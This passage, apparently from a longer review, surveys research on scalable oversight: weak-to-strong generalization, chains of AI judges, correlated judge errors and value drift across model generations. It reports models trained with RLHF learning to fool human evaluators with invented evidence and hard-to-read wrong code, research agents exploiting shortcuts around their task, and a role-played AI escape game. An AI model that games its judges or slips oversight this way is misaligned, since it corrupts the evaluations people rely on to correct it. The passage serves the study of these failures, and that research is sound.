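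The models weren't trained directly on these people's verdicts. For the questions, the reward came from a model that predicted human judgments from either evaluations of similar answers or general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because the researchers had found that people checked code in roughly this way.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
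|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless.

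However, there is good reason to doubt that ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passages that the questions were about. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens (pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text provided. Training on such questions can still teach a policy to give convincing answers, but not correct ones.

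They reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance but the hacking didn't return, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

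Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited what the reward models saw, since real evaluators often can't read everything. The original paper doesn't mention these limits, so it overstates how typical its setup was. It is still useful evidence about what happens when a judge can't check the facts and a policy can't find them. Both are in a similar position when nobody can yet observe a plan's effects.

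### From mathematics to questions of value

Hacking can occur outside mathematics because it requires only a policy that produces varied outputs and a judge with consistent biases. Results from essays and medical answers confirm that it does. Habits such as writing confidently may carry over especially well because they depend little on the subject. A policy that learned to write care plans from a weaker judge's scores could use the same reassuring tone for every patient, while learning to weigh comfort against honesty would take judgment about each case.

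Training against a model's verdicts on such work doesn't always fail. It improved the stories in the fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues, although the judge there started out equal to the policy, not weaker.

Nobody has yet shown that a trained critic would protect a judge in disputes about values, where there may be no error to point out. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. A critic rewarded for rejections could object to any care plan, since every plan gives up something of value, and a word limit wouldn't make those objections fairer.

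Measuring the result would also be difficult. The DeepMind group suggests replacing the true answers with judgments from a more powerful model kept out of training. But gpt-oss-120b had that role in the reasoning-judge experiment, and the policy learned to fool it. People with only a few minutes per answer may be no more reliable. A convincing test would use a judge to train a clearly more capable policy on value-laden work, then give independent experts enough time and evidence to decide whether the work had improved.

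## Whether a strong model can learn past a weak judge's mistakes

Training against a weaker judge doesn't always teach a policy the judge's mistakes. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy's accuracy rose above its judge's before falling. If a strong model could reliably learn the standard behind a weak judge's verdicts without the judge's errors, the judge's weakness would matter much less. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the usual test of this. The test leaves out reinforcement learning and measures what a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels.

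### Three models and one ratio

The design has three steps:

1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels for half of a dataset, then labels the other half. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. A large pretrained model, the strong student, trains only on the supervisor's labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on the correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the strong model can do at this task.

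The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been correct. The PGR doesn't show how large the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling model 62%, a student at 61% would also have a PGR of 0.5.

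Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the model had to predict which of two replies a person preferred.

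| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Typically about half with a GPT-4 student | A confidence loss, which raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Human preferences | Roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

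### Letting the student disagree

Plain training pulls the student's answers towards the supervisor's, including the wrong ones. The confidence loss also gives weight to what the student already thinks. For each question, it pulls the student's probability towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

where the student's verdict is 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student mostly keeps its view. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor has the most influence at the beginning, when the student still has to learn what the task is.

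This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse. It also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that should be "yes". The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the threshold to make half of the student's verdicts positive. A developer training a judge to spot rare harmful actions would have to estimate how rare they are, perhaps from the weak labels.

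In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from a given supervisor. In bootstrapping, the supervisor labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on. With two intermediate models, chess accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

The chess results also show a weakness of PGR. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so a positive value doesn't mean that the supervisor's labels helped the student.

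Four of the 22 language datasets came from a collection called ETHICS, and they are the closest to judging right and wrong. Three are about whether a statement is just, whether an excuse is valid, and whether a description of someone's character fits what they did, and the fourth is about utilitarianism. The published charts replace dataset names with random numbers for confidentiality, so they don't show how well weak supervision worked on any of the four. The headline figures are medians over all 22 datasets, and they could look just as good if weak supervision had worked poorly on all four.

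### Why preferences did worst

Predicting human preferences is the task closest to specifying values, so its PGR of roughly 10% is the most worrying result. Burns and colleagues do not establish the cause, but their experiments offer some clues.

Copying the supervisor's errors late in training is probably not the main cause. Using the true answers to stop training at the best moment would have raised PGR by only about 5 points on preferences, compared with 15 on the language tasks.

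A better explanation is that the students hadn't already learned what makes a good reply. They were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. When the researchers first trained them to predict the text of the conversations, including replies that people had rejected, PGR rose by 10 to 20 points. This extra training used no preference labels, so it couldn't have taught the students which replies people liked. When the researchers also stopped training at the ideal point, PGR reached 30% to 40%, about as high as plain training achieved elsewhere.

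Preferences may also be harder to learn. "Does this sentence follow from that one?" has a fairly definite meaning, while "Which reply is better?" combines accuracy, tone, length and whatever else the raters cared about. A small supervisor might rely heavily on one of these, such as length, and a student could easily learn to do the same.

### Errors that are hard to copy

Random mistakes in a supervisor's labels mostly cancel out, as does noise in a judge's rewards, but a student can learn consistent mistakes along with the task.

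Burns and colleagues tested both extremes on science questions, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, it hardly improved on them. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student did much better than its labels. In another experiment, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, so the student could copy it without any skill. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

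In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. But these supervisors were small language models, whose odd mistakes probably don't appear much in human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that a future model might copy human mistakes far more easily, because it will have learned from enormous amounts of text that contain them.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that connects the student's gain to its failure to copy. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student and its supervisor. Under their assumptions,

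student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric and treats each function the student could learn as a point in a region. The truth lies inside the region, but the supervisor's labels may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, that nearest point is closer to the truth than the labels are, by at least the misfit. If the labels lie inside the region, the student can copy them perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

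The convexity assumption holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer, but not in general when it adjusts the whole network. The student must also be able to represent the truth, though a second theorem allows for a small shortfall and a limited number of labels. Without these assumptions, disagreement with the supervisor does not prove improvement. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) derives a much more general limit, which for the same two numbers allows the student's error to be as high as (√0.10 + √0.04)², or about 0.27. A student that disagrees with its judge's labels could therefore be much better or much worse than the judge.

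### What the student must already know

Weak labels can only direct a student towards a concept the student has already learned. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by repeating the weak-to-strong experiment on the same models at different stages of pretraining. The students were 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, supervised by one-billion-parameter models and tested on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

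The first 15 or so versions of Pythia did worse than their supervisors. Later versions did better than their supervisors, and eventually accuracy stopped rising and just fluctuated.

Their theory explains this pattern in a simplified setting where the correct concept is a direction in a space with very many dimensions. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and from there the student can't learn sufficiently hard concepts even with correct labels. Pretraining gives the student a starting direction close enough to the correct one for training on the labels to bring it closer, until the supervisor's consistent errors prevent further improvement. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the example, but in simulations starting points up to about 50 degrees away worked. When training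 continued too long, the student's performance fell back towards the supervisor's.

Yao and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could read the correct answers from each version's activations. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in the weakly supervised student's performance. Some of that relationship follows from the setup, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on the same frozen activations. The result shows that students trained on weak labels do well at the stages when they could also have done well with correct labels.

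Burns and colleagues found that training a model on weak labels can make a concept easier to read from its activations. On a selection of language tasks, a linear classifier trained on the true answers was 72% accurate using a base model's activations and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels. A model fully trained on the true answers was 82% accurate. A model trained on weak labels can therefore contain better information than its answers show, but extracting it this way requires true labels.

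In all these experiments, the student may have seen the tasks, or discussions of them, in its pretraining text. A model could not learn things that no human knows that way. To test a case without this advantage, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label photographs for a much newer vision model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express, at least for recognizing objects in photographs.

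### Learning to predict the judge

A student can also learn to give the answer the judge would give instead of the true one. This failure is behind the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* problem, in which a reporter might describe what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Training rewards this directly because the labels are the judge's answers. With unlimited data, plain training would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

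Burns and colleagues saw this starting to happen. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Its answers also matched the supervisor's more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have been copying some of the mistakes.

Copying a weaker model can make a strong model worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student with 7 billion parameters initially solved 56.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Its teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. Training the student to match the teacher's word choices lowered the student's score to about 50%.

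Feng and colleagues then compared the teacher with its own earlier self. For each word or word fragment the student might write next, they computed

log(teacher's probability after training) − log(teacher's probability before training)

and used this as a reward. If reinforcement learning had doubled the probability of a word from 10% to 20%, the student earned log 2, or about 0.69, for choosing it. Subtracting the earlier probability removes most of what the small model believed anyway and keeps what the training taught it. The same student then rose to 63.1%, and a student that started at 72.5% rose to 77.6%.

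This is a promising way to learn from a weak model without inheriting its limits. But the teacher improved by training on mathematics problems whose answers were checked. If it had trained instead on a weak judge's opinions about care plans, the difference between its two versions would also contain the judge's errors.

### Confident mistakes where the judge is unsure

A strong model that departs from its weak supervisor's judgments may be wrong to do so. Osooli and colleagues looked for pairs of replies where the weak model was unsure which was better, giving the better reply a probability between 25% and 75%, while the strong model was confidently wrong, giving that reply less than 25%. They call the share of the strong model's errors that fit this description "blind-spot deception", although the measure detects overconfidence, not intent.

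The experiments covered four combinations of training methods on two datasets about harmlessness and helpfulness, all with Llama models. The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. It was highest when the weak model was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and the strong model by reinforcement learning from the weak model's feedback. On the other dataset, the worst combination used a weak model trained only to imitate good replies, so neither way of training the weak model was always safer.

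The share was higher when the strong model's confidence varied more from example to example, with a rank correlation of 0.929. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variation as an early warning. It could be useful because measuring it requires no true labels. But the correlation rests on only eight results, and it is partly arithmetic, since a model whose probabilities all lie near 50% can't be confidently wrong.

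These errors are a problem for methods like the confidence loss, which work by letting the student overrule its supervisor. When the student overrules an unsure judge, a developer who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell whether the student has found the judge's mistake or made its own.

### Moving to a different set of preferences

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student model that learns preferences from one dataset can apply them to another. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The researchers trained a weak model on one dataset, had it label more of that dataset for the student, and then tested both models on all three datasets of that kind. The experiments used Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters, and Qwen models with 1.7 billion and eight billion.

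On their training datasets, the Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap by plain training, far more than the 10% that Burns and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the Llama student had already been trained as an assistant, so it started out better at recognizing good replies. The gaps were also only about 2 to 5 percentage points. For one Qwen pair the gap was under a tenth of a point, so a gain of 2.21 points became a PGR of about 2,700%. With gaps this small, plain differences in accuracy are more informative than PGR.

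By that measure, the results are better than the paper's title suggests. With plain training, students beat their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the dataset they had trained on and 2.4 points on the others. In 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, the student beat its teacher 22 times, tied once and lost once by 0.04 points. The confidence loss was unreliable, doing better than plain training on the training dataset in six of the twelve cases and worse in the other six.

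Beating the teacher is a low standard on unfamiliar data, though, because the teacher learned from the same dataset as the student. Plainly trained students scored 1.0 point below the strong ceiling on the original dataset and 6.4 points below it on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. The rest would have remained even with correct labels, because the meaning of "helpful" varies slightly between datasets. The datasets differ in their prompts, the style of their replies and the instructions their raters followed.

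Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student for moving its internal activations too far from where they were before training. In one Llama experiment, it raised the student's lead over its teacher from 1.7 to 3.6 points on the original dataset and from 1.5 to 8.2 points on an unfamiliar one. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This fits the idea that the pretrained model already had a broader representation of helpfulness, which training on one dataset had narrowed. In one Qwen experiment, however, the anchored student did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset, at every anchoring strength tested.

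### AI agents that look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found much better methods than people had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model with half a billion parameters, a strong one with four billion, and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

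One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a student can use a label without simply believing it. It starts with the strong model's own opinion, estimates how often the supervisor errs on examples of this kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model thinks reply A is better with probability 80%, but the supervisor prefers B. On examples like this one, the supervisor chooses B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is. The probability that A is better becomes

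(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The supervisor's label lowers the probability but doesn't reverse the conclusion. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the method repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for being confident and consistent. If the student gave A a 90% chance of being better when A came first, it should have given B a 10% chance when B came first. This check is useful because it requires no labels, but a student that always predicted what the judge would say could also be perfectly consistent.

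According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough for the method to correct many labels.

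The agents also looked for ways around the task. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On coding problems, one ran the programs against tests and read off the results. The researchers disqualified these entries.

A more basic limit is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. No method trained on the true labels, but the agents relied on scores based on those labels to search for methods. The success on mathematics suggests that the best method wasn't just fitted to one test. But for a new kind of value judgment, the agents would have no PGR with which to judge their methods. They would need another signal, and the tricks they found on easier tasks suggest that they would exploit its flaws.

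Later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), similar agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and could beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, who each had up to eight hours and a single attempt. As with PGR, this approach needs a failure that someone already knows how to measure.

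### Training a stronger judge from a weaker one's labels

If weak-to-strong generalization works for values, a developer could use a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger judge. The weak judge would label plans whose consequences it can follow. The strong model would learn from these labels what counts as a good outcome, without anyone having to write the standard down, and then apply that standard to plans whose consequences only it can foresee.

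Burns and colleagues suggest eliciting a strong model's knowledge of whether an action is safe or a statement true, and ideally using it as a reward. They say this plan assumes that the base model doesn't already have long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its trainers, and that the concept it learns will survive whatever optimization developers apply to it. The concept must also be "natural" to the model and extend to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood as much as the model does. They don't assume that anyone has settled what human values are, because they aim only to align a model well enough to do safety research without causing a catastrophe.

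The assumption about the concept is the hardest to check, because several concepts can fit the same labels. Suppose a weak judge labels 1,000 proposed changes to hospital software. In 950 cases, the tests correctly indicate whether the change is safe for patients, and the judge labels it correctly. In the other 50, the change looks safe in the tests but would harm patients, and the judge approves it. A student that learns "looks safe in the tests" matches all 1,000 labels, while one that learns "is safe for patients" matches only 950. Plain training therefore favours the wrong concept, unless the right one is much easier for the student to represent.

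Removing the 50 bad labels would leave the two concepts tied, and which one the student learned would depend on its habits from pretraining. The developer would also have to find those labels, and the judge's confidence may not help, since nothing in the tests would have lowered it. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

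Correct labels on easy cases also don't always teach a model to handle hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with the right answers. The models did better on puzzles overall than they did without puzzle training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better and sometimes slightly worse.

Training a policy against the new judge would push the policy to exploit any difference between the concept the judge learned and the intended one. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their students predicted preferences and did not train a policy on the results. Le and colleagues also had the student pick the best of four replies, and ANCHOR improved its choices. Picking from four replies applies much less optimization pressure than the long training runs in which policies learned to fool their judges.

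The most useful labels would come from cases where the two concepts disagree. If experts investigated even some of the 50 changes, or waited to see what happened to patients, their verdicts would provide evidence that "looks safe in the tests" is the wrong concept, which thousands more ordinary labels could not do. But the developer would have to suspect this confusion to look for it.

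## Using each model generation to judge the next

A developer might avoid many of these problems by keeping the gap between judge and policy small. A trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger model passes, it judges the next. Google DeepMind's researchers call this bootstrapping in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and they expect already aligned AI systems to align their successors better than people would. This works only if each model is aligned, because a model that other safeguards merely prevent from causing severe harm may not try its best to align the next one.

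*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes such a chain. Agent 0 provides evidence that Agent 1 isn't covertly pursuing a hidden goal, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that if the gap between successive agents is small, each agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next. Developers already do part of this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes that model as "mostly evaluated by Claude".

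Some evidence suggests that small steps help. In the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, intermediate models improved the results on chess but not on human preferences.

### A few large steps or many small ones

Small steps are easier, but a chain has more of them, and any one can fail. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Dividing one large step into five is therefore worthwhile only if the large step would succeed less than 77% of the time. To match a single step that succeeds 90% of the time, each of the five would have to succeed about 98% of the time. With a 5% risk of failure at each step, the chance that no step has failed drops below half at the 14th step.

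Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the risk at each step depends on the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In their games a judge, which they call the Guard, tries to stop a policy, the Houdini, from getting past it. The judge's chance of success is

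1 / (1 + 10^((policy's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The judge succeeds half the time if the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

Each model has a general rating, taken from a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. It also has two ratings in each game, one as judge and one as policy, which the researchers estimated from matches between the models. They then fitted a line relating general ratings to game ratings.

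In theory, this line has a plateau at each end. Below some minimum ability, getting a little smarter doesn't help, just as a slightly smarter toddler would still lose every game of chess. Above some maximum, more ability doesn't help either, as with tic-tac-toe players who already play perfectly. Between the plateaus, the slope shows how much a model's general ability helps it in the game. If the slope is steeper for policies than for judges, oversight gets harder with each generation even when the gap in general ability stays the same.

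### Finding the best number of steps

To find the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues compared every number from 1 to 20. For each number, they divided the total gap equally among the steps and multiplied together the judge's chances of success at each step. They chose the number with the highest product.

The answer depends on whether the game favours the judge when both models are equally capable. The table applies their formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to both sides.

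| Judge's lead at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% |

If the judge has a lead of 400 points, a single step across the whole gap leaves the two sides even. Two steps of 200 points leave the judge 200 points ahead at each step, so it succeeds 76% of the time per step and 57.7% of the time overall. Without a lead, the judge is the weaker player at every step, so each added step gives it another chance to lose. In this example, the judge's lead matters far more than the number of steps, which suggests that developers should look first for forms of oversight that favour the judge.

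Engels and colleagues applied the method to four games: a debate, a party game about spotting a secret opponent (Mafia), a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape its developer's control. With the best number of steps for a gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
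| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The trends with model capability were more encouraging. In debate and the escape game, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at beating a judge. In the code game, general ability helped the policy more than the judge because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder for judges to detect.

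The 400-point estimates are extrapolations, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points on the leaderboard. They assume that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau. In the code game, even the strongest policies won little more than half their games against the weakest judges, so the 10.0% estimate is far worse than anything the researchers observed.

The estimates also assume that every policy tries to beat its judge, as the researchers instructed it to. A chain of mostly well-behaved models would fail less often. But the calculation is too optimistic in treating a policy that loses one game as a trustworthy judge in the next. A developer who catches a model hiding a flaw in code has a good reason not to make it the next judge.

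### How long a trained judge stays useful

A developer could also keep the same judge for several generations, perhaps after fine-tuning it for grading. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested how well such judges grade answers from newer models.

The researchers divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. They fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods for each. They trained one version of each judge on the weaker group's answers and another on the stronger group's.

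All nine judges trained on answers from the older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from the newer, stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The old judges had learned to recognize the mistakes of a particular generation. The newer answers were not simply harder to judge, since eight of the nine judges trained on them were more accurate on them than on the older answers.

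After further training on the stronger group's answers, two of the three older judges tested came within a point of judges trained only on those answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind. Judges had more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

A loss of a few points per generation seems manageable, but the remedy requires correct labels for the newer model's answers. Singh and colleagues had an answer key, but in a chain of judges evaluating plans or questions of value, the labels might have to come from the judge that needs updating.

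### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

The 77% figure for five steps was calculated for independent failures. If the same cases would fool every judge in the chain, all five steps could succeed together up to 95% of the time. But in the remaining 5%, every judge would make the same mistake, so adding judges would not reveal it.

Similarity between a judge and the policy it is judging does more damage, because it lowers the chance of success at each step. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models that assess the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept it with probability

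p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the judge and the policy each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim only 1% of the time, so the judge misses one in ten of the policy's mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.56, both accept it about 6% of the time, and the judge misses about six in ten, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

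Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 91% have a similarity of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full metric also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

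Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without an answer key, and all nine favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

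The same paper also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This is a problem for a chain of judges, especially if it uses successive models from one developer. Such models are a natural choice for keeping the capability gap between judge and policy small, but they are also likely to share training data and methods, and therefore mistakes.

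Newer studies found the same problem in stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. Each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference labels may explain some of this, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

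In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in each pair were related. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Choosing a judge from another model family does little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in the models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

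Weaker models may be more useful as a second check. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones increased the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the three best frontier models was still the most accurate, so a developer might not give old judges an equal vote but keep them to flag cases for people to examine.

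Developers can find some mistakes that two models share without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Whether errors in values build up differently

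Later evidence can expose a factual mistake even if every judge in the chain has made it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Experiments and the theory of relativity eventually led physicists to abandon it. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that developers can't rely on this process to make AI safe, because a mistaken assessment could lead them to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

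Evidence may never expose a judge's mistake about values. If a judge wrongly predicts that nurses will cope with the hospital's merged drug tables, reports of wrong doses will show the error. But a judge that gives too little weight to wrong doses can still rate the merger a success given the same reports. A successor that learned its values from that judge would probably do the same.

Small changes could accumulate this way. In the earlier example of two plans, the correct value of the disaster was −1000, and a judge wrongly chose Plan A if it valued the disaster at anything milder than −240. If each generation considered the disaster 10% less bad than the previous one did, the 14th successor would value it at about −229 and choose Plan A. This could happen if a bias in training pushed every generation in the same direction.

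Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report a related kind of drift in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They repeatedly trained models on their own outputs, using each updated model as the teacher for the next round. Although the feedback was harmless and the models initially refused the harmful requests used in training, they gradually became much more willing to help with other harmful requests. They did not get worse at mathematics or instruction following, so tests of those skills would not have revealed the change. The experiment had no separate judge, and a standard safety benchmark easily detected the drift. A gradual change in how a model weighs comfort against honesty would be much harder to measure.

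Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can miss slow drift. If each generation changes its verdict on 2% of a fixed set of cases, ten generations could change as many as 20%, though every comparison would show only 2%. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring models that improve themselves, therefore measures drift from the initial model.

This comparison needs care because later models may have more knowledge, and their judgments should then differ from the first model's. A developer could reduce the problem by giving every generation the same detailed descriptions of outcomes and having it rate only how good or bad each one is. Better forecasts should not change those ratings much, so a steady trend in them across generations would suggest a change in values. People would still have to decide whether the change was an improvement, and the first model's ratings would be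 a poor guide to cases nobody had considered when it was trained.
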